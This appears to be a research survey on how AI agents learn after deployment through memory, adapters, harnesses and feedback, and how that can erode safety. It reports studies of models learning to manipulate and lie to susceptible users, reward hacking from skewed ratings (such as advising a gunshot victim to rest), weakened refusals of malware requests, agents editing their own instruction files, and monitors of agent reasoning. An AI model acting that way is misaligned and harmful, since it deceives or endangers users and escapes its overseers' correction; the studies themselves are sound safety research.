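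In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to identify them from the descriptions in its context and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could therefore earn the extra reward from the 2% without losing any from the rest. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

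The remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario this stopped the lies, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, didn't reduce the harm much but improved scores on the standard tests.

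These results are from 2024, and the model had only eight billion weights. The users were other language models that had been told what to reward. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible, although the effect persisted without that hint. Nobody has shown that live training on real people produces targeted manipulation. Han and colleagues' experiment supports only the broader point that a model will learn whatever earns positive reactions, including behaviour that makes it less useful.

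Cursor's argument is therefore strongest when users can tell whether the work is good before they react. A programmer quickly notices code that doesn't run, but the customer with the imaginary booking finds out at the airport, long after giving a thumbs-up, and the susceptible therapy user may never complain. Harm can be delayed in programming too. An edit with a hidden security flaw counts as a success under Cursor's measure until someone finds the flaw, which can take months.

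### Learning from what users say next

Other systems base their rewards on what users do or say after a response. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains an agent on records of real shopping sessions. The agent learns to give a higher rank to the product the customer bought, and to use the customer's next message to improve its previous response. A purchase is a clear signal, but it comes before the customer knows whether the product is any good.

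*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent while its user works with it. After each response, a judge model reads the user's next message and rates the response 1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward, so "that worked" counts in the response's favour and a repeated request counts against it. When a message also explains what went wrong, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint. The agent then trains to answer as it would with the hint in its context, a form of the self-distillation that Fallah and colleagues used. These explanations are less common than votes, so the system uses both. It trains after every 16 examples without interrupting the user.

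In the tests, language models played three users with simple preferences. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions a small Qwen model needed before it satisfied a user's preference three times in a row without being told.

| Average sessions needed | One model for each user | One model shared by all three |
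|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints together | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Votes only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0, which stores text and leaves the weights fixed | 15.1 | 14.5 |

For a single user, training the weights was no faster than saving notes. Training had a clear advantage only when all three users shared a model, perhaps because their preferences were related. Sharing a model also means that one person's feedback changes the answers other people get, which doesn't happen with a private memory file. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model give false information to others.

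## How much do the fast layers improve a system compared with training its weights?

The experiments on memory, adapters, harnesses and live training used different tasks, models and feedback, so their results don't show which method helps most. Researchers from UC San Diego and Apple made a direct comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026). They gave one model the same tasks in the same order and varied only how it learned from them. Keeping past attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Training weights raised it to 37.0% at best, and doing both raised it to 51.6%.

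### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

The model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights. The 109 tasks came from four environments. The agent fixed 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library for scientific data, and did 21 chores in simulated apps, such as sorting photos into folders. It also took 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and repaired 44 faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in the same environment are similar, so what the agent learns about the database while repairing one query could help it repair the next.

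For each task, the procedure was:

1. The agent makes 16 separate attempts with the same context and weights. The share that succeeds is its score for the task.
2. The environment returns the results and brief feedback, such as how many tests passed.
3. The agent learns from the attempts by keeping some in its context, training on them, or both.
4. It makes another 16 attempts at the same task and learns from those too, but they don't count towards the score. Self-distillation gets a further 16.
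5. It moves on to the next task.

If cⱼ of the first 16 attempts at task j succeed, the score for an environment with N tasks is:

S = (c₁/16 + c₂/16 + … + c_N/16)/N

Here an agent is scored on each task before learning from it, so it can't raise its score by remembering answers, as it could in the simulated bank test, which repeated the same 97 tasks. Any gain has to come from earlier, different tasks. The simulated apps are a partial exception, since their 21 tasks are three variants each of seven templates.

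The harness retained experience by replaying whole past attempts before the new task, including the environment's responses and the final result. It didn't summarise them or search for relevant ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four rules for choosing which attempts to keep. The best rule kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts once the space was full.

The two training methods were GRPO, which rewards attempts that beat their group's average, and self-distillation. Both trained an adapter that persisted from task to task. The core weights stayed fixed, so the results may not hold for retraining a whole model.

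### Memory helped most, and training added a little

Mirtaheri and colleagues ran every method on five random task orders. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much an average would typically vary with a different set of orders.

| Method | xarray | Simulated apps | Simulated laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% ± 0.4 |
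| Self-distillation alone | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% ± 0.3 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% ± 0.7 |
| Retained experience, best rule | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% ± 1.0 |
| Retained experience and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% ± 1.3 |

Retained experience beat GRPO by far more than chance could explain. Even the worst of the four rules averaged 43.5%.

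Combining them probably helps, but this is less certain. With the best rule, adding GRPO raised the score in four of the five task orders, by between 0.4 and 6.7 points, and lowered it by 0.6 points in the fifth. More than half of the total gain came from one order. But GRPO also raised the average under the other three rules, and it added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two other environments that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested with one task order each.

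Training with GRPO helped most when the memory rule kept failed attempts as well as successful ones, adding 6.3 points. Keeping only the successes added almost as much, 5.9 points, without any training. Developers should probably try better memory rules before paying for a training system.

In the database environment, GRPO alone scored 33.1% and the best use of retained experience scored 32.7%. The difference is smaller than either standard error (1.1 and 1.5 points), so the two effectively tied. This environment had about twice as many tasks as the others, which gave the adapter more training. Keeping failed attempts in the context gave no improvement here.

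The experiment's turn limit probably made memory look better than it would in ordinary use. Mirtaheri and colleagues cut the limit for the xarray tasks from the usual 250 turns to 40, and an attempt failed if it ran out of turns. Seeing past attempts helped the agent finish in time. With a looser limit, the agent without memory would probably have finished more tasks. Memories from the other three environments also improved the agent's success on xarray, so part of the gain came from general working habits rather than knowledge of the library.

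The agent also had 32 attempts at each task and could save a success from any of them. If it succeeds 10% of the time, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. A deployed agent often gets only one attempt, so it would collect useful examples more slowly. GRPO wouldn't work at all with only one attempt, because it needs several at the same task.

### What the agent stopped checking

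With past attempts in its context, the agent no longer had to rediscover how each environment worked. In the simulated apps, it almost stopped looking up the documentation. It read less of the xarray code and spent less time surveying the simulated laboratory. But it also began to skip checks that the new task needed.

In one ordering of the tasks, the last database task was to repair a query that sorts loans into "Gold" and "Non-Gold" and counts each group. Without learning, the agent ran a query before submitting its answer in all 16 attempts. In the attempt that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, it saw 16 Gold loans and 154 others. With retained experience, it submitted its answer without running anything in all 16 attempts.

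Adding GRPO reversed much of this. Across the database tasks, the share of attempts that included a trial query fell at first, as it did with memory alone, but then recovered almost to its original level. In the other environments, the agent still made few lookups but checked its work more often. For example, one task was to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people. In one attempt with memory alone, the agent asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. With both memory and GRPO, it asked for $29.75 and read back the payment requests before submitting. The agent succeeded in all 16 attempts with both, compared with 10 with memory alone.

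A likely explanation is that GRPO trains on attempts the agent makes while it can see earlier ones. If an attempt copies a shortcut and fails while others in its group succeed, the training makes that shortcut less likely. In self-distillation, a copy of the model acts as teacher and sees a successful attempt at the same task, or feedback if there isn't one. The teacher may go straight to the answer, and the agent then learns to skip the checks too. Mirtaheri and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

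It's also unclear how much the extra checks contributed to the higher scores. Every version failed the loan task, whether or not it ran a query, because the grader accepted the two rows only in an order that the task didn't specify. On another database task, the agent with memory and GRPO ran a query in every attempt and succeeded in two of 16. With memory and self-distillation, it never ran one and succeeded six times. To find out, someone would have to force or forbid the checks and compare the results.

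Memory and an adapter that develop together can also come to depend on each other. Mirtaheri and colleagues removed either the memory or the adapter from agents that had learned with both, then tested them on tasks they had already seen. On xarray, one agent succeeded in 43.8% of attempts with both parts, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the memory. In the simulated apps, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. An operator who clears an agent's memory but keeps its adapter could therefore leave the agent worse than it was before it learned anything.

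### When training the weights works better

Fallah and colleagues got the opposite result with CLaaS, where a model had to follow the rules in its system prompt while under attack. With feedback from earlier attacks in its context, the model's score fell slightly, from 27.2% to 24.1%, although a difference that small could be chance. Self-distillation, the least effective method in the Apple experiment, raised the score to 75.2%.

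| | Apple and UC San Diego experiment | CLaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix code and queries, use apps, take measurements | Obey rules despite an attacker |
| What the tasks share | One environment | The need to put the system prompt first |
| Text kept in context | Whole attempts, up to 75,776 tokens | Attacks, verdicts and feedback, in a prompt of up to 20,000 tokens |
| Experience | 21 to 44 tasks per environment, with 32 or 48 attempts each | 100 scenarios, with up to three attacks each |
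| Self-distillation updates | Three per task | Up to 50 while an example stays in use |

The two tasks call for different kinds of learning. An agent working on xarray lacks facts about the library, which it can get from past attempts. In CLaaS, the model already had the rules but didn't stick to them under pressure. Each scenario combined different rules, so an old attack revealed little about the next one. Fallah and colleagues also point out that the attacker needs only one weakness, while the model has to follow every rule at once. But the written feedback after each broken rule repeated that the system prompt takes priority over the user, and training on that feedback could make following this priority a habit.

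The version with memory was also weak. It stored the attacks but not the model's replies, so the model had no examples of a successful defence. The harness had to instruct the model not to follow the old attacks in its context. A better memory might have narrowed the gap. In the Apple experiment, self-distillation may have had too little training, with only 66 training steps over the 22 xarray tasks.

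*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and finds that the best one depends on what changes. The model first learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA, which rewrites prompts, quickly improved the finance results but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. A form of self-distillation finished at or above its starting level in all three areas.

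The results changed when the model had to learn facts that people had recently updated on Wikipedia. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned fewer new facts than GEPA but did so without losing old ones. It did badly at predicting whether a company's share price would rise in the month after its annual report, a task in which luck largely determines the reward.

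GEPA's forgetting occurred because it kept everything in a single prompt and its scoring covered only the new facts, so nothing discouraged edits that damaged answers about the old ones. Text updates don't have this flaw in general, since a memory store can add an entry without rewriting the others.

Training can also supply a skill that a small model lacks. In a simulated version of Gmail, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model completed no chains of three dependent steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. After training on a stronger model's successful sessions, it completed 40.0%. Written lessons raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 32.4% to 46.5%, but that model could already do some of the work.

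### The same weights in two harnesses

A developer can also improve a model's results by changing how the harness handles its history. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models but no more than 62.7% with the standard one, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% in November 2026.

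The standard harness carries forward the notes the model writes. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning level | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model did better on the adapted harness with reasoning turned off than on the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. Preserved reasoning probably can't explain that, so how the harness manages the rest of the history must matter too. On games the model solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one.

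The dispute over which harness to use began with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly. ARC Prize began publishing both scores in September.

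Both scores are useful, since the standard harness makes it easier to compare models and the adapted one is closer to what customers use. The core weights still mattered a lot. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, the older model fell far short of solving the public games. These results cover learning within one game, so they don't show whether an agent can keep improving over months.

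### Can context alone support long-term learning?

Letta, which sells memory systems, argues for keeping what an agent learns in its context, mainly because text is easy to read, correct and restore, and because the agent can learn from written explanations as well as from scores. Letta accepts that models reason less well as their context fills up, so it proposes that agents reorganise their notes between sessions instead of accumulating raw records. The agent would resolve contradictions and draw general lessons from particular cases.

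Letta argues against training weights partly because models are too large for a developer to save a copy after every update. That is true of full models, but an adapter is a small file that can be saved each time.

One argument for training the weights is that the context has limited space. In the Apple experiment, an agent using one rule for retaining experience filled the available space after about three xarray tasks and could keep nothing from the next 18. The model also has to reprocess the retained text for each new task, which an adapter avoids.

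A deeper argument is that expertise is more than a collection of notes. Someone with a dictionary and a grammar book can slowly translate a Japanese sentence but can't hold a conversation, because that requires using thousands of words and rules without looking them up. An agent doing research or maintaining a large program may likewise need many lessons at once, some building on others. They might not all fit in its context, and even if they did, the agent might not combine them correctly.

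Retrieval only partly addresses this argument. A memory store can be much larger than the context, and search works well when a task needs a few separate facts, such as that a local database must be started before running refund tests. It works less well when a task draws on almost everything the agent has learned. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many lessons a task requires at once.

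Mirtaheri and colleagues provide a little evidence in favor of training weights. On xarray, with the rule that filled the context early, the agent's memory was full by the end of the fifth task. Over the remaining 17 tasks, the agent succeeded in 39.2% of attempts with memory alone and 43.5% with both memory and GRPO. The adapter may have kept learning after the memory was full, but training on the first few tasks could also have produced the difference. When the harness instead replaced old attempts with new ones, GRPO made no difference on average. All of these experiments are far too short to show what happens over years.

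Letta expects agents to use both text memory and weight training. It predicts that developers will eventually save space in the context by training weights on what agents have learned in text, for instance by generating practice conversations from the agents' notes. If a new core model makes the old adapter useless, the developer could use the same notes to train another one.

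## Can safety training wear away when only the fast layers change?

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its core weights. New memories, tools and harness code don't change those weights, but they can still change how often the model refuses. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning changes it in unintended and sometimes harmful ways. They tested changes to the weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in which the harness calls the model).

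### Fewer refusals after ordinary coding work

Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B 160 requests to write malicious software, such as spyware and ransomware. It refused 159 of them (99.4%). The agent then worked through 50 ordinary software problems in three rounds, summarising useful strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, it refused 87 of the same 160 requests (54.4%), and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25%, the agent neither refused nor wrote code that counted as a successful attack.

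The agent's success rate on ordinary software problems rose from 46% to 60%. An operator who measured only that would have approved the update.

The agent produced these memories itself from harmless work, but the memories weren't the only thing that changed. Before the learning, the system prompt was one sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also told the model to learn from earlier successful tasks and included a long passage about software engineering. Shao and colleagues don't report a control with similar instructions and equally long harmless text but without the learned strategies. The lessons themselves may therefore not be the cause, since any long text about getting code to work might weaken refusals.

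The setting seems to matter. Shao and colleagues gave the same malicious requests to another model, Qwen2.5-72B, in two experiments. Before any learning, it refused 36.3% of them in the first and 46.3% in the second. In the second experiment, memories from simple programming exercises cut refusals to 11.9%. That drop is much larger than the difference between the two starting points, so the risk to an operator is real even though its cause is uncertain. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because removing bad lessons won't help if the problem is the length or framing of the text.

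### Repeating whatever earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow misleading feedback. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a new request and a record of past actions with their user ratings.

In one case, the record showed that refunds satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and that explaining a policy did so only 2% of the time. When a customer then asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order and gave the success rate of refunds as its reason. In a medical case, patients had left angry ratings after the agent sent them to hospital for what turned out to be minor problems, and high ratings after it reassured them. When a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest, Gemini suggested resting, breathing steadily and drinking enough water.

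This is reward hacking without any training. Without the records, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer. With them, unsafe answers in one run ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 told the gunshot victim to call an ambulance, reasoning that the low ratings seemed to come from patients who had no emergency.

These cases show what models do with a badly skewed record, but not how often real use would produce one. The records were hand-written and extreme, and the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. Real ratings could still be skewed in the same direction, because a patient who dies after bad advice can't leave a rating.

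To see whether the habit could develop by itself, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, starting with an empty memory. The agent's safety on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60, then collapsed shortly after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent built its own memory, but another language model played the customer and supplied the ratings. Under the rating instructions printed with the experiment, the simulated customer is supposed to give a high score only if a sales representative lies about a drone, so at least some of the simulated feedback was designed to reward bad behaviour.

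Newer models mostly behave the same way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 40 such cases. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers. The reminder in the last column was a safety instruction added to the prompt.

| Type of case | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
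|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas, with or without memory, so a model can have access to a skewed record without following it. The sales figures are less informative than the others because nearly half the answers were unsafe even without memory. The report shares authors and methods with the original study, so it extends the finding to newer models but isn't an independent replication.

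### Tools that agents make or download

An agent can save a small program it wrote for one task and reuse it in another. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive and could write a reusable tool to do it. The second archive contained a file whose path pointed outside the chosen folder, so a tool that didn't check paths could overwrite a system file. On average, the eight models tested acted unsafely in 65.5% of the pairs. The worst, GPT-4o, did so in 76%.

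In almost half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool was secure but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Reusing a tool for a different job can also be dangerous. In a separate example, an agent wrote a program to make two folders identical, then reused it when a user wanted to update a single settings file. The program would have deleted every other settings file in the destination folder.

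These results show that agents write and use insecure code, but they don't show that learning made the agents less safe. A test of that would give the second task to an agent with no saved tool and check whether it wrote equally insecure code. Liu and colleagues report a failure rate of zero before learning and 24% to 56% afterwards, but they count only failures in which the agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent without one scores zero by definition.

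The test of downloaded tools has a similar limitation. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects, creating 371 samples, and asked six models to package each project as a tool. The best model rejected only 7.3% of the samples, and two models rejected fewer than 1%. However, the models were instructed to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference. The result shows that agents trust outside code too readily, but an agent can do this without having learned anything in service.

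### How a harmless workflow removed refusals

The workflow experiment does compare the same system before and after a change. Shao and colleagues optimised a Qwen2.5-72B system for programming exercises, using software that searches for a better sequence of steps. In the winning workflow, the model wrote three answers and picked the best one. Accuracy on the exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of malicious coding requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

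The new workflow doesn't mention safety or encourage harm. In Shao and colleagues' example, the model chose the most complete of three malicious programs because that one best matched the request.

Much of the fall in refusals may come from making three attempts at each request. If the final step chooses any answer with code over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and the attempts are independent, that would happen 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows how a harness can weaken safety without making any single answer less safe.

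### A comparison with agents that don't learn

A more independent test, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), comes from the University of Virginia and several research institutes in Tübingen. It simulates a workspace for a personal assistant, with email, calendars, and financial and health records. One copy of the agent learned from ordinary tasks by editing its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then turned learning off and gave the same safety tests to this copy and to one that had never learned. They tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

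The agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none. This exaggerates the difference, because Das and colleagues revised the tests to find ones that only the learning agent failed. Across all the versions they tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, but the versions still came from a search for failures, so they don't show how often agents fail in everyday use. Learning also raised task completion on the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%.

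The agents without learned text had shorter contexts, so this experiment doesn't rule out an effect of length either. Das and colleagues attribute the extra failures to learning as a whole, not to particular edits, because they didn't test agents that differed in only one edit. But the saved updates suggest how the harm could have arisen. Some agents turned a lesson from one task into a rule for all future tasks, which then took priority over their original safety instructions. Others saved a fact without recording when it applied. One agent's tool hid private details only if the caller asked it to. Agents that edited their tools and skills failed most often, on 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for those that edited their instructions and 37% for those that edited their memory.

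### Safety loss from harmless fine-tuning

Training on harmless data can weaken refusals too. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and earns rewards for correct solutions. A Qwen coding model with seven billion weights refused 31.3% of malicious coding requests before this training and 0.6% afterwards. On HarmBench, a broader set of 400 harmful requests, its share of safe responses fell less, from 70.5% to 63.5%. Safety therefore declined most in coding, the kind of work the model had practised.

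The invented problems contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues also trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning, and its rate of safe responses on HarmBench fell even further, to 52.25%. They suspect the main cause is the pressure to do well at the task, but the experiment can't confirm this because both methods apply that pressure. Catastrophic forgetting may also contribute, since refusing is an old skill that the model didn't practise during the new training.

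A model that operates a computer showed the same pattern. After it trained on exercises it had created itself, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before the training, it refused to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it did. Das and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and others, who found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety alignment, and a 2026 study by Goel and others, who found that training for helpfulness can make a model careless with private information.

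Training an adapter can probably wear away safety training too, although the experiments by Shao and colleagues don't compare adapters with full retraining. A customer who trains an adapter on company code also gives the model no reward for refusing, and Thinking Machines found that an adapter can learn as much as full fine-tuning from a small dataset. Apple's instruction to test each adapter for safety is therefore sensible. Detaching an unmerged adapter would at least restore the original refusals.

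### How much safety did the remedies restore?

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. For memory, they told the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. For workflows, they told the model not to choose an unsafe answer. For self-training, they trained the model further on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety.

| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
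|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies in memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Misleading ratings in memory | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Three answers and a choice | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Self-training of a 7B base model | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

None of the remedies fully restored safety. The memory reminder recovered only slightly more than a quarter of the lost refusals, though it didn't lower the agent's score on ordinary software problems. Extra safety training reversed most of the loss in the last row, but that loss was small.

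In the newer tests by Liu and colleagues, the effects of reminders varied widely. With a reminder, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 100% to 0% in the sales cases but stayed at 100% in customer service. The reminder made two other models' sales results worse. A warning about downloaded code cut Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95% to under 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86% to 3%, but Doubao Seed 1.8 still failed 83% of the time. Some models can evidently detect malicious code but don't check for it unless prompted.

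Outsiders can also plant false memories in an agent's store, and research on contaminated memory has produced stronger remedies. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models a mixture of correct and misleading memories and compared a safety prompt alone with the prompt plus a tool for correcting memories. In the first round of questions, Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers 76.9% of the time with no protection, 49.1% with the prompt and 20.4% with the prompt and tool. On multi-step tasks, where the misleading memories described procedures, the same protections lowered the rate only from 77.1% to 69.5%.

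Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, protect the skill library instead of relying on the model to resist what it reads. Their method, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent uses it:

1. A critic model reads the new skill and its history, gives it a risk score and marks any unsafe passages.
2. Another component deletes those passages or narrows a rule that is too broad. It can't add text.
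3. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score.
4. When a later task needs a skill, the system favours those with high estimated usefulness and low risk.
5. If tasks that use a skill keep ending in harm, the system retires it.

In later tasks that were harmless in themselves, harm occurred 21.3% of the time without protection and 4.0% of the time with SafeEvolve. Agents using SafeEvolve also completed fewer of those tasks, because some deletions removed steps they needed. A second version tests each edited skill on harmless tasks before accepting it. It reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points, slightly less than the first version, but kept task completion within 1.3 points of the unprotected system. Half the learning tasks in this experiment contained harmful instructions, so the results don't show how well SafeEvolve would work on the subtler problems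 that come from harmless experience.

*TAME* (2026), which presents another protected memory system, argues that most existing methods cause trouble by using task success as their only reward.

An operator can also check the agent's reasoning before it acts. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checks Kimi K2.5's written reasoning for risks it mentions but does not resolve, such as private details that remain in the plan. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of the harm from tools and skills. The reasoning behind a tool call can look harmless because it doesn't mention that the tool itself leaks data.

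### Could learning change an agent's goals?

These experiments measure what agents do. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues more broadly that learning after deployment could change what an agent is trying to achieve. Safety training is normally among the last things to shape a model before release, but an agent that keeps learning will also be shaped by what it learns afterwards. The abstract of a talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, similarly notes that many alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging model.

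One concern is that a deployed agent learns from whatever job it has, whereas during training a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. There is some evidence for this in agents, such as the habit of refunding everyone and the needless questions that Cursor's Composer learned to ask. But an agent can develop a new habit without a new goal, as with the refunding agent, which was still trying to satisfy customers as instructed in its prompt.

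The essay also predicts that agents will think about their goals and keep the conclusions. An agent that should be both helpful and honest will face cases where it can't fully be both, and it might decide that one always comes first. In a chat without memory, that decision disappears when the chat ends, but an agent with memory can save it and apply it to every later task. Over time, the agent might replace many values with one broad principle, as some people do when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. It might then act on that principle where the original values would have stopped it.

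One objection is that an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers could train it not to question its instructions. The essay argues in response that planning already involves choosing smaller goals, and that some developers want their models to examine their values. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse its core values after careful reflection. But the essay acknowledges that it is less clear whether an agent would also question its highest goals.

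Shared memory could then spread a changed goal. Several copies of Claude Code can already work from one CLAUDE.md file, so a line that one copy writes can affect the others. The essay draws on Alex Mallen's argument that some values are especially likely to spread this way. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to future copies, unlike one that only wants to finish today's task.

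In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps its core instructions in a file called SOUL, which the agent can edit. The stronger models rewrote their SOUL files in response to what they read, while the weaker ones mostly didn't. Reassuringly, agents that started with strict safety instructions made far fewer changes.

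Liu and colleagues then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried to trick them with instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often than before with all four models, and for Qwen3-32B the rate fell from 53% to 33%. The test used only 30 attacks. Many of the popular posts on Moltbook also happened to be about safety, so a community with other interests might have had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that agents will rewrite their own standing instructions after reading other agents' posts, but it doesn't show an agent adopting a harmful goal and passing it on.

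The main reply to these worries is that readable memories also make an agent easier to monitor. If an agent has to save its conclusions in ordinary language, a person or another model can look for a changed goal before the agent acts on it. A filter can check what the agent kept instead of everything it saw. The essay itself lists this as a benefit and describes the risks as much worse when nobody can read the updates.

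It also matters whether there is a limit to how far updates can move the agent from the version that evaluators tested before release. Text memories help because an operator can delete them to return to that version. Limiting the size of the memory isn't enough, since a single well-rated refund seems to have changed the simulated service agent's behaviour. Limiting how far the agent can move also makes testing easier, although reproducing months of accumulated memory in a test remains difficult.

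What the OpenClaw agents learned was readable, but they spread it across SOUL, notes, logs, skill files and changes to Python code, so a monitor that reads only the main memory file would miss much of it. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent whose whole character is in a few files could start another agent with the same character without access to the weights.

Developers may also have a reason to give up these protections. According to the essay, readable, bounded updates will probably be enough for most office work, but the hardest research might require unlimited changes to the weights. If agents updated this way turn out to be much more capable, competition could push companies to release them.

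## Why did testing miss the faulty updates at OpenAI and Anthropic?

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's GPT-4o model new weights, then withdrew them within days because the model flattered its users. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that made it perform worse for weeks. None of them changed the core weights. Both companies had tested their changes before release and later published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

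### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff usually test many small training adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate it. Part of the training is reinforcement learning with a mix of rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers and for answers that users like.

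OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

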